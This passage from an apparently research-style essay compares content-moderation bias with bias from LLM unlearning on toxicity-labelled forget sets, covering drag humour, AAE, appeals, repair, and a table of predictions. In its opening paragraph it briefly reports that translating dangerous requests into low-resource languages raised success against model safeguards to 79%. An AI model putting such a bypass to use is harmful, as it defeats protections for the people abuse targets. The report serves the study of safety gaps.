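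A developer can't protect these groups just by unlearning less, because a model that still writes convincing abuse of transgender people gives harassers a tool. The languages that platforms neglected may also be a weak point for language models. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which translating dangerous English requests into languages with little training data raised their success rate against a model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. That experiment tested refusals rather than unlearning, and newer models may do better, but an unlearning update based on English abuse could similarly leave abuse in Burmese or Tigrinya untouched.

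### One post or a whole pattern

In moderation, each error affects a particular post. If a platform had used the classifier from the earlier hypothetical collection, it would have removed 4,750 harmless comments in African American English (AAE) and left up the other 42,750. Commenters could still have written as they liked, though some might have become more cautious.

Unlearning has no such boundary. Training the model to forget the 4,750 comments changes weights that it also uses for the other 42,750 and for every later conversation in AAE. Isolated mistakes, however, do less harm than in moderation. One participant in the survey by Haimson and colleagues lost videos of cats playing with feathers because a site classified them as sexual, but one equally odd mistake in a large forget set would hardly change a model. The errors on mock impoliteness and on posts about racism are a greater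 risk because they recur.

Removing toxic posts can also distort online discourse as a whole. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) examines this effect using Perspective's scores and tweets from a sample of 432,882 American accounts. Its examples include toxic tweets rewritten in non-toxic language. A developer could put similar rewrites in a retain set, so that the model unlearns the insult but not the topic. Such rewrites wouldn't protect mock impoliteness, because a polite version of the drag queen's tweet loses the joke.

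### Who notices

People often know that a post has been removed, even if they don't know why. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) point out in *(In)visible moderation* that the process behind a removal is largely invisible, which makes bias hard to assess. Users come up with their own explanations of what triggers the system, which Mayworm et al. call folk theories. "Wipipo" came from such a theory. The theory may have been wrong about the exact trigger, but journalists and the company learned from it where to look.

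Users of an unlearned model get no such clue that something has been removed. Someone who asks for jokes to open a drag show and gets a bland list hasn't seen what the model would have written before the update, and may conclude that chatbots aren't funny. The developer can compare the two versions, but will find this difference only if they think to test drag humour.

Haimson and colleagues had to rely on surveys because platforms keep their removal records private, but anyone can run thousands of prompts through a model whose weights are public. If the weights from before unlearning are also public, they can measure the damage directly by comparing the two versions.

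A company that has evidence of bias may not act on it. According to press reports that Haimson and colleagues cite, Facebook's researchers found in 2019 that a proposed system for Instagram would automatically disable Black users' accounts 50% more often than white users'. Managers stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias.

### Appeals and repairs

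Platforms generally let users contest a removal. The Homoculture's *LGBTQ Content Moderation Is Still Failing Queer Creators* describes an Instagram post in Brazilian Portuguese that honoured older lesbians whose relationships others had passed off as close friendships. Meta removed one of the post's images as hateful conduct and reversed the decision only after the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, chose to hear the appeal. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, calls user appeals largely opaque. However, the Board invited public comments when it reviewed the removal of two trans users' photos in 2022, and Hindi (2024), in *Study*, describes this as a unique chance to hear from trans users.

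Nobody can appeal a comment's inclusion in a forget set. The comment's author probably doesn't know it was included, and the developer couldn't restore it to the model because no part of the model corresponds to that comment.

Mistakes in moderation and unlearning are also repaired differently. Facebook stopped 10,000 deletions a day by changing how its software ranked attacks. A developer who finds that the threshold was too low can correct the forget set, but then has to rerun the unlearning from the original weights, which is feasible if the developer kept a copy. People who have already downloaded the flawed version will go on using it. Moderation errors can also be hard to undo, since a restored post may be useless to its author if the conversation ended weeks ago, and losing an account can mean losing years of contacts.

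Rules that punish only one kind of error make both problems worse. Sulmicelli (2023) warns in *Algorithmic content moderation and the LGBTQ+ community's freedom of expression* that if the law penalises platforms for harmful posts they miss, they will remove more to be safe. He recommends that regulators, including those who apply the European Union's Digital Services Act, require transparency without creating that incentive. A developer whose model is graded only on its toxicity score has the same reason to remove too much.

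### Who has the context

A platform usually knows who wrote a post, who it replies to and whether the two people follow each other, but it doesn't always use this information. Dwoskin and colleagues report that Facebook hid comments, accompanying photos and profiles from the people who reviewed hate speech, to protect users' privacy. A developer who builds a forget set from web text often has none of this information, because the collection may contain only the words. Errors from missing context are therefore likely to be at least as common in a forget set as on a platform.

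Someone using a language model can explain that the jokes they want are for a drag show and that the performers are friends, whereas a moderation system that scores one post at a time gets no such explanation. The model can use that explanation if unlearning has left it able to tell a friendly insult from a hostile one. That ability matters even to a developer who doesn't want the model to write reclaimed slurs, because the model may have to summarise, translate or moderate text that contains them.

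### Which findings carry over to models

When a moderation error comes from the text itself and recurs across many posts, the finding is most useful for predicting what a model will lose through unlearning. The predictions in this table are inferences, because no study has tracked the same labels from their use on a platform to their use in unlearning.

| Finding about posts or accounts | What it predicts for unlearning |
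|---|---|
| Drag queens' friendly insults get high toxicity scores | The model may write less mock impoliteness, or mistake it for abuse |
| Systems remove posts that describe racism | The model may avoid or soften first-hand accounts of discrimination, if a similar system chose the forget set |
| Polite white nationalist posts get low scores | The model will probably keep its ability to write polite racism |
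| Platforms miss abuse in less widely used languages | The model may still write abuse in those languages |
| Sites remove trans people's photos as adult content | Nothing for toxicity labels on text; possibly some loss if a guard model also selected sexual text |
| Trans and Black users report losing more accounts | Nothing directly, because account removals depend on a platform's rules, user reports and appeals |
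| Violence followed missed incitement in Myanmar | Nothing about scale, because a social network also spreads posts to millions of people |

A developer can check the first two predictions on a sample of the forget set before changing any weights. They can ask people who know drag culture to count the friendly insults, and people who write about racism to count the accounts of discrimination.
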